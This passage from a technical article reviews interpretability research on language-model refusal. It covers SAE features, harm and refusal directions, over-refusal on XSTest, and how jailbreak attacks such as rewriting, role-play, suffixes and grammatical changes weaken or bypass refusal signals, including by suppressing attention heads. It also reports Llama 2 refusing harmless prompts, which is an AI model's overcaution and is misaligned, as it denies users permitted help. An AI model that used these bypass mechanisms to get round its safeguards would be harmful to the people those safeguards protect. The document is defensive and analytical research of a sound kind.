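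The score also depends on the model. Swain and Dutta found that their candidate features in Gemma-2-2B pointed slightly towards the refusal direction, with a mean cosine of 0.033, compared with −0.003 for random features. In Qwen3-8B, the features they rated most important for jailbreaks pointed away from it, so ranking features by this score would have put them at the bottom.

Yeo and colleagues also had mixed results. Choosing the features with the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction across all layers worked on Llama 3.1 8B but failed on Gemma 2 2B, probably because too many of these features came from around the layer where they had measured that direction.

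### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates how much each feature affects the first word of the reply. It approximates an experiment called activation patching, which compares a request that the model refuses, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, with one that it answers, such as one for instructions to build a cake. The refusal begins with "I" (as in "I am sorry") and the answer with "Here". A researcher replaces an activation from the first run with its value from the second and measures the change in

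$$m = P(\text{“Here”}) - P(\text{“I”})$$

Doing this separately for every feature would take far too long. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as the feature's activation $f_i$ changes, to estimate all the effects at once:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\left(f_i^{\,\text{answer}} - f_i^{\,\text{refusal}}\right)$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 in the refused run and 0 in the answered one, and each unit of activation lowers $m$ by 0.06. The estimated effect of replacing the first activation with the second is $-0.06 \times (0-5) = 0.30$, a large shift towards answering. A feature with the same activation in both runs has an estimated effect of zero.

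This works only if the two prompts have similar lengths, which is hard to arrange with real requests. Yeo and colleagues avoided the problem by running the same harmful prompt twice, the second time with the refusal direction removed so that the model complied. They also averaged the gradient over ten points between the two runs, because a gradient taken at one point can be misleading over a large change.

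Used on its own, the method still produced a poor selection of features. In Gemma, the top features often concerned subjects such as creativity and programming syntax. The score measures only how a feature changes the likelihood of "I" relative to another first word, not its effect on the rest of a refusal. A feature for code or creative writing may well affect whether a reply opens with "Here" without having anything to do with harm. The method worked better on Llama, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to a different activation function in that model's SAEs.

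They got the best results by combining the two scores. In each layer, they first kept the ten features whose decoder vectors were most similar to the refusal direction. They then averaged each remaining feature's attribution score over the prompt's tokens and kept the 20 features with the highest averages across all layers. The first step removes features for things like programming syntax. Taking ten features from every layer prevents the layers closest to the refusal direction from filling the list.

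To separate harm from refusal, they repeated the procedure for seven categories of harmful request, including fraud and illegal activity. They treated features that appeared in the lists for all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest as harm features. This division is reasonable, but every harm feature had already passed a test of similarity to the refusal direction. Features chosen only because they respond to rule-breaking content may have a weaker link to refusal.

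### Gradients of the refusal direction

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for features that affect the refusal direction from earlier layers. They worked with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and measured how far the activation at layer 15 pointed along the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. For each token $t$ they then calculated the gradient $g_t$ of this quantity with respect to the activation at layer 5. A feature's score is the match between the gradient and its decoder vector, added up over all tokens:

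$$s_i = \sum_t g_t \cdot d_i$$

The score includes effects that pass through the layers in between, which a direct comparison with the refusal direction misses. The highest-scoring features were often about rule-breaking or harm. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, they included features for scams, fakes and hiding things. For a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, they included features for infectious disease and death. The model normally answered both questions, but it refused when the researchers added some of these features. Its refusals matched the added feature, so with the scam feature, for example, it declined to explain how to scam people.

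A high score shows that a feature could push the model towards refusing, even if the feature was not active on the prompt. The scam feature can score highly on an innocent question about payment because making the question look like a scam would change the reply. The method is therefore good at finding rule-breaking features that can cause refusals, but less suited to explaining a particular refusal. Lee and colleagues also suspected that it would work less well on prompts the model already refuses, because pushing further might change little. They tested only three handmade prompts and chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

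### Activation differences compared with attribution

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI compared features chosen by activation with features chosen by attribution. They studied one model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and another that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they steered with the top 100 features from each method, one at a time.

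More of the features chosen by attribution changed the unwanted behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same feature ranked highest by attribution in both cases, and it was also the strongest for producing either behaviour. A labelling model that saw only the text on which this feature was most active described it as long political argument. Steering with it made the replies provocative and aggressive, which someone searching the labels would not have expected.

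The two scores used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method. The activation score compared a misaligned model with an aligned one, while the attribution score compared one model's good and bad replies to the same prompts. Still, Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern within one model. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the ten features with the greatest effect on the answer included eight of the ten with the highest attribution scores, but only three of the ten most active. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

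The OpenAI design would also suit jailbreaks. If a model sometimes refuses a harmful request and sometimes answers it, a researcher can compare attributions for the two replies. Because the prompt is the same, a difference in topic can't explain the result. The feature activations on the prompt are also the same, so the comparison can identify features that influence the outcome but can't show whether their activation predicts it.

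### Using a base model's features in a chat model

Many public SAEs are trained on base models, but the refusals researchers want to study happen in chat models. Yeo and colleagues used base-model SAEs for both of their chat models. To test how well this worked for Gemma, they trained five of the SAEs further on chat conversations and compared how well each version reconstructed the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the original direction and its reconstruction was 0.86 for the base version and 0.98 for the chat version. Squaring these figures shows that the two versions captured about 74% and 96% of the direction.

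Replacing the chat model's activations with reconstructions from either the base or the chat SAEs preserved at least 98% of the model's performance on its own replies. That percentage comes from the usual measure, which compares the damage from the replacement with the damage from removing the activations altogether. The gap between the two versions is larger in raw prediction loss, which rose by about 0.15 on average with the base SAEs and about 0.03 with the chat SAEs. Yeo and colleagues considered the difference unimportant for their study because they chose features from the prompts rather than the replies.

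The poor fit may matter most at the special tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. These tokens are rare in the ordinary web text used to train base models, but Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features are most active on them. The poor fit should therefore affect a piracy feature that responds to words in the request less than a feature for the decision to refuse.

Kazei found a worse fit in Qwen3-1.7B, where an SAE trained on the base model explained only about half of the variance in the chat model's activations just before the reply. The SAE still contained a feature that could make the model begin its replies like refusals, so an SAE that fits poorly can still contain useful features, but failing to find a feature in one is hard to interpret. An earlier check gave an explained variance of 82%, but it used activations from four layers earlier than the layer on which the SAE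 was trained.

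## Checking whether a feature tracks the topic or the intent

A feature can pass every search method and still respond to something other than requests to break a rule. The clearest published case is a neuron in layer 38 of Qwen3-32B, not an SAE feature, but the same doubts apply to both. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) describes the neuron as active on references to illegal or prohibited activities, mostly software piracy and illegal drug use. The paper's general finding is that a single neuron can control whether a model refuses.

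The neuron activates most strongly on very different kinds of text, including a technology blog that declines to explain how to pirate apps, a forum's list of banned subjects, a study of young adults who had used cannabis and ecstasy, a passage about drug dogs at festivals, and a page selling the drug clenbuterol. Its activation peaks on words such as "condone" and "illegal drugs". None of the 15 passages in the neuron's profile is clearly a request for help breaking the law. The neuron seems to respond to prohibited activity as a subject, whether the writer wants to take part in it, study it or stop it.

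Even that description may be too simple. The neuron's most negative activations come largely from text about specific criminal cases, including the conviction of a man for distributing copies of two video games, which is surely software piracy. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the neuron separates general discussion of prohibited activity from concrete instances. They say that a neuron with the same number in layer 14 of Qwen3-14B separates rule-breaking from enforcement. That may be a different neuron, but the description doesn't fit the one in Qwen3-32B, whose strongest activations include both.

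### What a feature may track instead of intent

A feature tracks intent if it separates requests for help with breaking a rule from other text on the same subject. Intent here means what a reader would infer from the request, since the model has no other evidence of it. At least six other properties of a text can produce a similar separation.

| Property | Pattern in the data | Control |
|---|---|---|
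| Topic | High on harmful and harmless requests about piracy alike | Harmless requests about piracy |
| Trigger words | High on "pirate" in any sense, low on harmful requests that avoid such words | Harmless prompts with the words and harmful prompts without them |
| Reporting or condemnation | As high on news, policies and warnings as on requests | The same activity written as a request, a report and a condemnation |
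| Text style | High on one dataset and low on another | Harmful and harmless prompts from one source, in one format |
| Position in the prompt | High at the same place in every prompt | The same request after neutral text of different lengths |
| Language | Separates the two groups in English but not in other languages | Checked translations of the same prompts |

Topic is hard to rule out as the explanation for a feature's activity because models represent it early. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort harmful requests into ten categories, such as controlled substances and violence, using Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the last token of the prompt. The average AUROC was 0.90 at the first of 28 layers and 0.94 at the layer they chose using separate data. With shuffled labels, it was 0.50. Every prompt was harmful, so the classifier must have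 relied on differences between kinds of harm. A feature that separates drug requests from fraud requests is therefore unsurprising, but it will correlate with refusal whenever the model refuses one subject more often than the other.

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, found that 21 of 25 features chosen for jailbreak defence were active almost only at the first token. A wrapper that puts text before the request moves the request away from that position, so these features would be inactive on it. A researcher might mistake this for a sign that the model no longer recognises the harm.

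A feature's relation to refusal can reverse when the prompt's language changes. In a small experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, one feature was more active on refused prompts in English but more active on answered prompts in Japanese. In a logistic regression of refusal on the feature's activation, its weight was 0.98 in English and −0.79 in Japanese. Many other features correlated with refusal more weakly in Japanese, Dutch and Spanish than in English.

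We should expect some weakening, because the experiment picked features for their strong correlation in English, and part of any such correlation is luck. Mislabeled replies may also explain the reversal. The model wrote only 30 tokens per reply, so a Japanese refusal with a long polite opening could have been labeled as an answer. Nobody checked the machine translations either. The result is a good reason to repeat a test in a second language, but weak evidence that features commonly change meaning between languages.

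### Crossing harm with alarming wording

Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, so harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in both harmfulness and wording. A four-cell design separates the two by adding harmful prompts in plain wording and harmless prompts in alarming wording. Kwon (2026) used this design in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* to find out which property matters more for refusal.

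Kwon took the harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and divided them using a list of trigger words about violence, drugs, fraud and similar subjects. The harmless prompts with alarming wording came from XSTest, a set of such questions, and the plainly worded ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Each cell had 120 prompts. Kwon fixed the word list and the labels before looking at the results.

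| Prompts | Qwen2.5-1.5B refused | SmolLM2-1.7B refused | Harm score in Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 100% | 66% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, plain wording | 100% | 59% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 59% | 12% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain wording | 8% | Not given | 0.035 |

The last column gives the average output of a probe that Kwon trained to recognise harmful prompts. This is a good result because the score hardly depends on wording among harmful prompts and stays fairly low on harmless prompts that sound alarming. A researcher can test an SAE feature the same way by computing its mean activation for each row. A feature that tracks trigger words would be high in the first and third rows, while one that tracks harm would be high in the first and second.

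Kwon summarised the refusals with a logistic regression, where $p$ is the probability of refusal, $H$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and $W$ is 1 for alarming wording:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_H H + b_W W$$

For SmolLM2, the weights were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming wording, so harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 ($e^{2.83}$) and alarming wording by about 1.7 ($e^{0.55}$). The weights for Qwen were 5.12 and 2.20, but the harm weight is hard to interpret. Qwen refused every harmful prompt, so an ordinary fit could keep improving by raising the harm weight without limit, and the reported value must depend on how the fitting procedure limited that weight.

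SmolLM2 is more informative because it refused only some of the harmful prompts, so wording could affect whether it refused. Kwon considers the gap between 66% and 59% a small but real effect of trigger words. But if these cells also had 120 prompts each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −5 to 19 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Text style is hard to control for, and the experiment does so only partly. The two harmless cells come from different datasets, so some of the difference between them may reflect how XSTest questions are phrased. Kwon therefore treats the effect of wording on harmless prompts as an upper bound. The harm weight has a similar weakness, because all the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and none of the harmless ones did. Only the comparison between the two harmful cells keeps the source fixed. Prompts are also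 "plain" only by the standard of the word list, which doesn't exclude one about destroying the boss's car.

### XSTest and over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some prompts use a word with two meanings, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others use a figure of speech, ask for a definition of something dangerous, or place violence in a video game. Other kinds include historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

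A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts, so Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe ones by changing the safe prompts as little as possible, such as turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person". These pairs are useful for testing features because the harm changes while most of the words stay the same. Similarly, Kazemi and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a question about murdering someone but not on one about where to find a murder of crows.

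Over-refusal was common in some early chat models. In 2023 the largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, those figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning the model had become too sensitive to particular words.

Yet some replies suggest that Llama 2 understood the context of a question as well as its words. It mostly recognised when a question was about a game or another safe setting, but refused anyway. When asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, it replied that it could not advise on killing, whether in a video game or in real life.

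Over-refused prompts (harmless prompts that the model refuses) help distinguish harm features from refusal features. Harm and refusal usually occur together, so both kinds of feature tend to be active on the same prompts. On an over-refused prompt, a harm feature should stay low while a refusal feature should be high. A feature for trigger words could also be high there, so the comparison should include harmless prompts that contain the same words but that the model answers.

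XSTest is less suited to studying a single subject. Its prompts use deliberately varied vocabulary, and there are only 25 of each kind, so a researcher testing a piracy feature will need to write more.

### Injecting trigger words

Another way to test for trigger words is to insert them into unrelated text. Ma, Liang and colleagues developed this test for features that seem to track step-by-step reasoning (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026), but it works the same way for rule-breaking features.

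Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated a feature most on average. They then inserted three of them into ordinary text, either at the start, spread throughout or in place of random words. They also tried inserting two- or three-token sequences chosen in the same way, or tokens together with the words that often precede them. They recorded the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$, the change in the mean divided by the typical spread between texts. For example, a rise from 1.0 to 2.2 with a spread of 1.5 gives a $d$ of 0.8. They sorted features by the largest effect from any kind of injection and also required a low p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if injection had no effect.

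| Cohen's $d$ | p-value | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Below 0.01 | Token-driven |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.01 | Partially token-driven |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.05 | Weakly token-driven |
| Below 0.2 | Any | Context-dependent |

A feature also counts as context-dependent if the p-value is 0.05 or more. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate reasoning features were at least weakly token-driven. Using the largest of several effects makes it easier for a feature to count as token-driven, but the proportions are high enough to cast doubt on any feature chosen by contrast alone.

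The result is harder to interpret for a piracy feature, because adding "piracy" to a text about gardening makes it a text that mentions piracy, and even a good topic feature might respond to that. A large $d$ is evidence against the feature tracking intent, but it doesn't show whether the feature tracks the topic or only trigger words. To find out, a researcher needs prompts that use "piracy" in another sense and prompts about piracy that avoid the word.

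### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing tests for the opposite failure, in which a feature stops responding even though the meaning is the same. Ma and colleagues used it on features that injection had not explained. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the examples that most strongly activated a feature and had it guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote ordinary texts meant to activate the feature wrongly, and paraphrased the examples in ways meant to avoid activating it.

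An ordinary text counted as a false positive if it reached more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original examples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it stayed below 5% of that activation. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early after finding three of each. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is very strict, since a thorough search may find a few counterexamples to almost any feature. For predicting refusals, how often a feature fails on the kinds of prompts people actually send matters more.

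Lin and colleagues instead measure how much of the activation survives. They compare the activation on the original passage with the activations on a paraphrase, on the same tokens in random order and on an unrelated text. The share retained by the paraphrase is

$$R_{\text{para}} = \frac{z_{\text{para}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

$R_{\text{shuffle}}$ is the same share calculated for the shuffled passage. The feature's score is the median share for the paraphrases minus the median share for the shuffled passages, taken over many passages. Suppose the activation is typically 12 on the original, 9 on the paraphrase, 5 on the shuffled passage and 2 on unrelated text. The original is then 10 above the level for unrelated text. The paraphrase keeps 7 of that 10, or 70%, and the shuffled passage keeps 3, or 30%, so the score is 0.4. A negative score means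 that the activation falls less when the passage loses its meaning than when it loses its original words.

Shuffling is a useful control because a paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words. Without this control, a feature for the word "piracy" could seem to respond to the passage's meaning just because the paraphrase also contains "piracy".

The paraphrase test is especially relevant to rewriting attacks. If a piracy feature scores low on the test, its activation could drop under such an attack merely because the wording changed.

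### Selecting features within matched pairs

The controls so far test a feature that a researcher has already chosen. Howard and colleagues built a control into how they selected features. They used 60 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from the public JailbreakBench collection and recorded SAE features in Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of each prompt. They labelled a reply as a refusal if it began with a known refusal phrase or contained a softer refusal phrase near the start.

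They then compared refused and non-refused prompts separately within the harmful group and within the harmless group. For each group $g$, they divided the difference in mean activation by the spread within that group's refused and non-refused prompts, $s_g$, and averaged the two results:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\frac{\bar f_{i,g}^{\,\text{refused}} - \bar f_{i,g}^{\,\text{non-refused}}}{s_g}$$

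Comparing within groups avoids the problem with pooled data, where a feature that only identifies harmful prompts also seems to predict refusal.

Howard and colleagues excluded features that were active on fewer than 1% or more than 80% of the prompts and kept the top 12 in each of three layers. They paired each one with a control feature that was active about equally often but had little relation to refusal. If a later experiment affects the selected features but not the controls, the difference is unlikely to be due to how often the features are active.

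The design does not fully control for topic. Each harmless prompt matches a harmful one in topic, but the comparison is between refused and answered prompts, which can still differ in topic. If the model tends to refuse both harmful and harmless questions about malware, a malware feature will score well on both the harmful and the harmless prompts. Avoiding this would require comparing refused and answered prompts within each topic, with several of each per topic.

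Qwen refused 91 of the 100 harmful prompts in the full collection, which left only a handful of answered prompts for the harmful half of the score. The same shortage affected the check on 40 harmful prompts that Howard and colleagues had kept out of the selection, where only three replies did not open with a refusal. Over the first four tokens of the reply, one late-layer feature was active 54 percentage points more often when the reply opened with a refusal. For a feature in an earlier layer, the difference was 11.5 points, with a 95% interval from −38 to 40. Even the larger difference is weak evidence because it relies on only three replies for comparison.

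GPT-5.4 Mini described these two features as responding to unsafe or abusive requests when it labeled them from activations at the end of the prompt, but to cautious or refusal-style wording when it labeled them from activations in the reply. A researcher who looked only at prompts could easily have mistaken them for rule-breaking features.

### A procedure for one piracy feature

A researcher can combine these controls to test a single feature labelled "software and film piracy", mainly with six short questions that differ in wording, topic and intent. The table gives invented questions and the activation to expect for each under four explanations of the feature.

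| Question | Trigger word | Piracy as a topic | Intent to pirate | Harm in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I pirate this film? | High | High | High | High |
| How do I copy rented films and sell the copies? | Low | High | High | High |
| How do the police catch people who pirate films? | High | High | Low | Low |
| Which pirate films are suitable for children? | High | Low | Low | Low |
| How do I forge a doctor's signature? | Low | Low | Low | High |
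| How do studios sell streaming rights? | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Fifty such sets, covering films, games, music and software, would give 300 prompts. The same people should write all six questions in a set and keep them similar in length and tone, so that style doesn't reveal which ones are harmful. They should also decide which are harmful before seeing any replies. Each set should also include two statements, one reporting an act of piracy and one condemning it. Each question should have a second version that starts with a few neutral sentences, and a fluent speaker should translate some of the sets into another language.

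For every prompt, the researcher records the feature's highest activation on the words of the question, the token where it occurs, and the activation at the last token before the reply. Averaging the two activations could hide a feature that responds to piracy in the question but is inactive when the reply begins. The researcher also samples several replies and labels each as a refusal, help or neither.

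The most useful comparison is between the question about selling copies and the one about the police. A feature that tracks intent should be more active on the question about selling copies, while one that tracks trigger words should be more active on the police question. If a feature is more active on the question about selling copies in at least 33 of 50 sets, that is good evidence against trigger words and topic as explanations, because a feature with no preference would do so only about 1.6% of the time, leaving ties aside. The question about the forged signature then shows whether the feature is specific to piracy or responds to harm in general.

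If the feature is about as active on the police question and the two statements as on the harmful requests, it doesn't track intent. If it is also active on the question about children's films and inactive on the one about selling copies, it probably doesn't track the topic either. A paraphrase score near or below zero would support the same conclusion. If adding a few neutral sentences at the start removes the activation, position is the likelier explanation. If the pattern disappears in careful translations, any claim about the feature should be limited to English.

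If the model refuses some of the police questions, the researcher can also compare the feature's activation on the refused questions and the answered ones. All the questions are harmless, mention piracy and have a similar form, so a feature that is clearly more active on the refused ones may be a refusal feature with a misleading label.

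## Comparing features on failed and successful attacks

A feature can track piracy well and still be equally active on failed and successful attacks. To test whether it predicts success, researchers need plain harmful requests that the model refuses, attacks that fail and attacks that succeed. Comparing the plain requests with the successful attacks shows what the attacks changed inside the model. Researchers also need the failed attacks to tell whether that change is related to success, but many studies keep only the attacks that worked.

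### Plain and disguised versions of a request

Yeo and colleagues kept the failures too. They started from WildJailbreak, a synthetic collection that includes harmful requests reworded to look harmless. About 70% of these rewriting attacks succeeded on each of their two models. GPT-4o then rewrote both the successful and the failed attacks as openly harmful requests, and the team kept only the pairs in which the model refused the open version. For each set of features, they measured how much of the activation $A$ the disguise removed:

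$$\text{drop} = \frac{A_{\text{open}} - A_{\text{disguised}}}{A_{\text{open}}}$$

If the activation is 10 on the open version and 6 on the disguised one, the drop is 0.40. The average drops were:

| Model | Features | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 0.10 | 0.05 |

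In both models, the activation of refusal features fell about four times as much in successful attacks as in failed ones. The harm features are the closest equivalent of rule-breaking features. In Gemma, they lost about half their activation in successful attacks and 30% in failed ones, so a weakened rule-breaking feature would be some evidence that an attack has worked. In Llama, they lost only a tenth even in successful attacks, so a piracy feature that behaved the same way would be about as active on a successful attack as on a request that the model refuses.

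Even Gemma's difference would be hard to use for prediction, because each drop is measured against an open version of the request, which a real attacker never sends. Suppose a piracy feature has an activation of 20 on one open request and 10 on another. A successful attack on the first lowers the activation by 49%, to 10.2, and a failed attack on the second lowers it by 30%, to 7.0. The successful attack has the higher activation, although it caused the larger drop.

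Yeo and colleagues give two possible reasons for the drop in Gemma's harm features. Most of the drop occurred at the special tokens that end the prompt, which suggests that these features also influence refusal directly. The disguised requests also tend to replace harmful verbs with vaguer ones, and SAE features are often sensitive to particular words. If the first reason is the main one, a piracy feature measured only on the words of the request would differ less between successes and failures than it does in the table.

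The pairs are also imperfectly matched. In one, the disguised version asks for a tool that collects videos for data analysis, while GPT-4o's open version adds that the collection is unauthorised. Refusal features were 91% lower on the disguised version, but a human reader might also find that version less harmful. The results also leave out most of the attacks, because Gemma refused only 38% of the open versions and Llama 42%.

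Wrapper attacks avoid the matching problem because they leave the request unchanged. When Yeo and colleagues appended adversarial suffixes to harmful requests, the activation of refusal features fell by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama, close to the drops for successful rewriting attacks. These figures don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. In one Gemma example, one word that framed the request as fiction caused a large part of the drop. After that word, weakening the harm features had much less effect on the refusal features. Yeo and colleagues infer that the word acts on refusal in a similar way to the harm features, but the refusal features were also already less active, so their activation had less room to fall.

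### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Llama's results would make sense if the model recognises harm and decides whether to refuse in separate steps. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of this by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the special tokens that close the user's turn.

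At each token, they located one cluster of activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful instruction | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
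| Refusing a harmless instruction | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's response at the end of the prompt. On jailbreak prompts, activations at the end of the prompt were generally closer to the cluster of prompts the model answered. For some kinds of jailbreak, though, activations at the end of the instruction stayed clearly on the harmful side. A rule-breaking feature measured there would be active even though the model was about to comply.

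Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction by taking the difference between the model's activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, according to their conference slides. To test whether the two directions differ in meaning, they appended a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

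The second result is weak evidence by itself, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal, and the refusal direction might favour it regardless of whether the model represents the instruction as harmful. A better test is to ask about an instruction that is harmful. When asked about an instruction to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", but it answered "No" after the researchers added the refusal direction. If that direction represented harm, adding it should not make the model deny that a bomb is harmful.

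They also noticed that a model may stop refusing a request when the closing special tokens are missing, which suggests that the refusal forms at those tokens. This is weaker evidence, because Yeo and colleagues saw the same effect in their models but attributed it to the unfamiliar prompt format, not necessarily to a loss of refusal features. The cluster results don't depend on this observation, since they come from prompts that include the tokens.

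These findings are another reason to measure a piracy feature's activation separately on the words of the request and at the end of the prompt. A drop at the end of the prompt could also reflect the response the model is about to write.

### How much perceived harm falls

Other attacks do reduce the harm signal. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested 26 kinds of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. They built a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at the end of the instruction. In most of the models, the similarity was lower for successful attacks than for the same requests without an attack. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

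Kinds of attack that lowered the harm signal more were not necessarily more successful. The two that usually lowered it most, labelled "distractors" and "poems", succeeded 79% and 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, while a role-play template succeeded 97% of the time. On Qwen1.5 14B, another role-play template succeeded about 96% of the time with a fairly small drop in the signal. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may detect the harm without refusing, or that its training to follow instructions may take precedence.

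This result compares different kinds of attack, and all the measured drops come from successful examples. So it doesn't refute the claim about outcomes, which has to be tested by comparing successes and failures within one kind of attack.

Ball and colleagues also estimated how much of the attacks' shared effect comes from lowering the harm signal. For each kind of attack, they calculated the average change it made to the activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other attacks that had succeeded. In Vicuna 13B, 2% of these attacks still worked. When they removed the harmfulness direction from the change before subtracting it, 48% still worked, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random vector. In MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness direction raised the share that still worked only from 5% to 7%. Lowering the harm signal therefore seems to be a large part of how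 these attacks affect Vicuna, but only a small part for MPT.

Which signal falls may depend on the attack family. In *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Tsinghua University, Southeast University and Microsoft measured both signals for successful attacks from three families. The table shows the pattern at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack family | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals in the reply |
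|---|---|---|---|
| Persona role-play | Present | Low | Strong |
| Rewriting by another model | Low | Present | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Surprisingly, the rewriting attack succeeded with the refusal signal present. This result also reverses the pattern that Yeo and colleagues found for rewriting attacks on the same model, where refusal features fell much more than harm features. The two papers used different attacks, and one measured SAE features while the other measured directions. Still, the conflict makes it risky to assume that all rewriting attacks affect a model the same way.

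The choice of layer may also affect the result. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. A measure of harmfulness taken in the middle layers may therefore partly measure refusal. Ball and colleagues used the middle layers of other models and checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it caused refusals, but adding a refusal direction would also cause them.

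When the harm signal returns in the reply, it is of limited use for predicting a jailbreak, because the model has already begun writing harmful text and the signal may come from that text. It therefore can't show that the model recognised the harm in the prompt, though it could help to stop a reply partway through.

Chua and colleagues also trained the models to activate both directions together on harmful prompts and replies. This cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its earlier level in each of their two main models. Because the training also included examples of refusals, the improvement is limited evidence that the missing link between harm and refusal had caused the failures.

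### Harm signals during successful attacks

An attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights for drawing on earlier tokens. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), Arditi and colleagues had already found that adversarial suffixes weaken the refusal direction and redirect attention in heads that contribute to it. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for heads that attacks weaken and heads that attacks do not affect.

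The study started with about 10,000 attacks and kept those that succeeded on a request the model otherwise refused. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B. The study measured how much each attention head's output at the end of the prompt contributed to the refusal direction.

| Heads | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 416 | 480 |
| Separate harmful from harmless requests and change little under attack | 80 | 43 |
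| Separate them but weaken under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Separate them and strengthen under attack | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. In a later experiment, suppressing eight of the weakened heads made both models comply with most harmful requests. Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's representation of harm without erasing it.

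The strengthened heads are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Yin and colleagues traced each head's activation back to the prompt tokens. The words of the original request affected the weakened and strengthened heads about equally. Relative to harmless prompts, the words added by the attack lowered the activation of the weakened heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the strengthened heads by about the same amount. The strengthened heads may therefore respond to text that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the request inside it. Putting harmless requests in the attack templates would test this.

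The heads that changed little are better evidence that some harm signal survives. Overall, though, the average size of head activations in the middle layers was 44% lower under attack in Llama 2 and 28% lower in Llama 3. Without failed attacks for comparison, it is also unclear whether either the drop or the surviving signal helps predict an attack's success.

Changing only the grammar of a harmful request can stop a model from refusing it, even when the model still recognizes the harm. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) put 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench into eight grammatical forms, including the original commands, and tested them on 16 models. It counted a request as successful if any of ten attempts worked. For every model, the most successful form had a success rate 15 to 71 percentage points higher than the command form.

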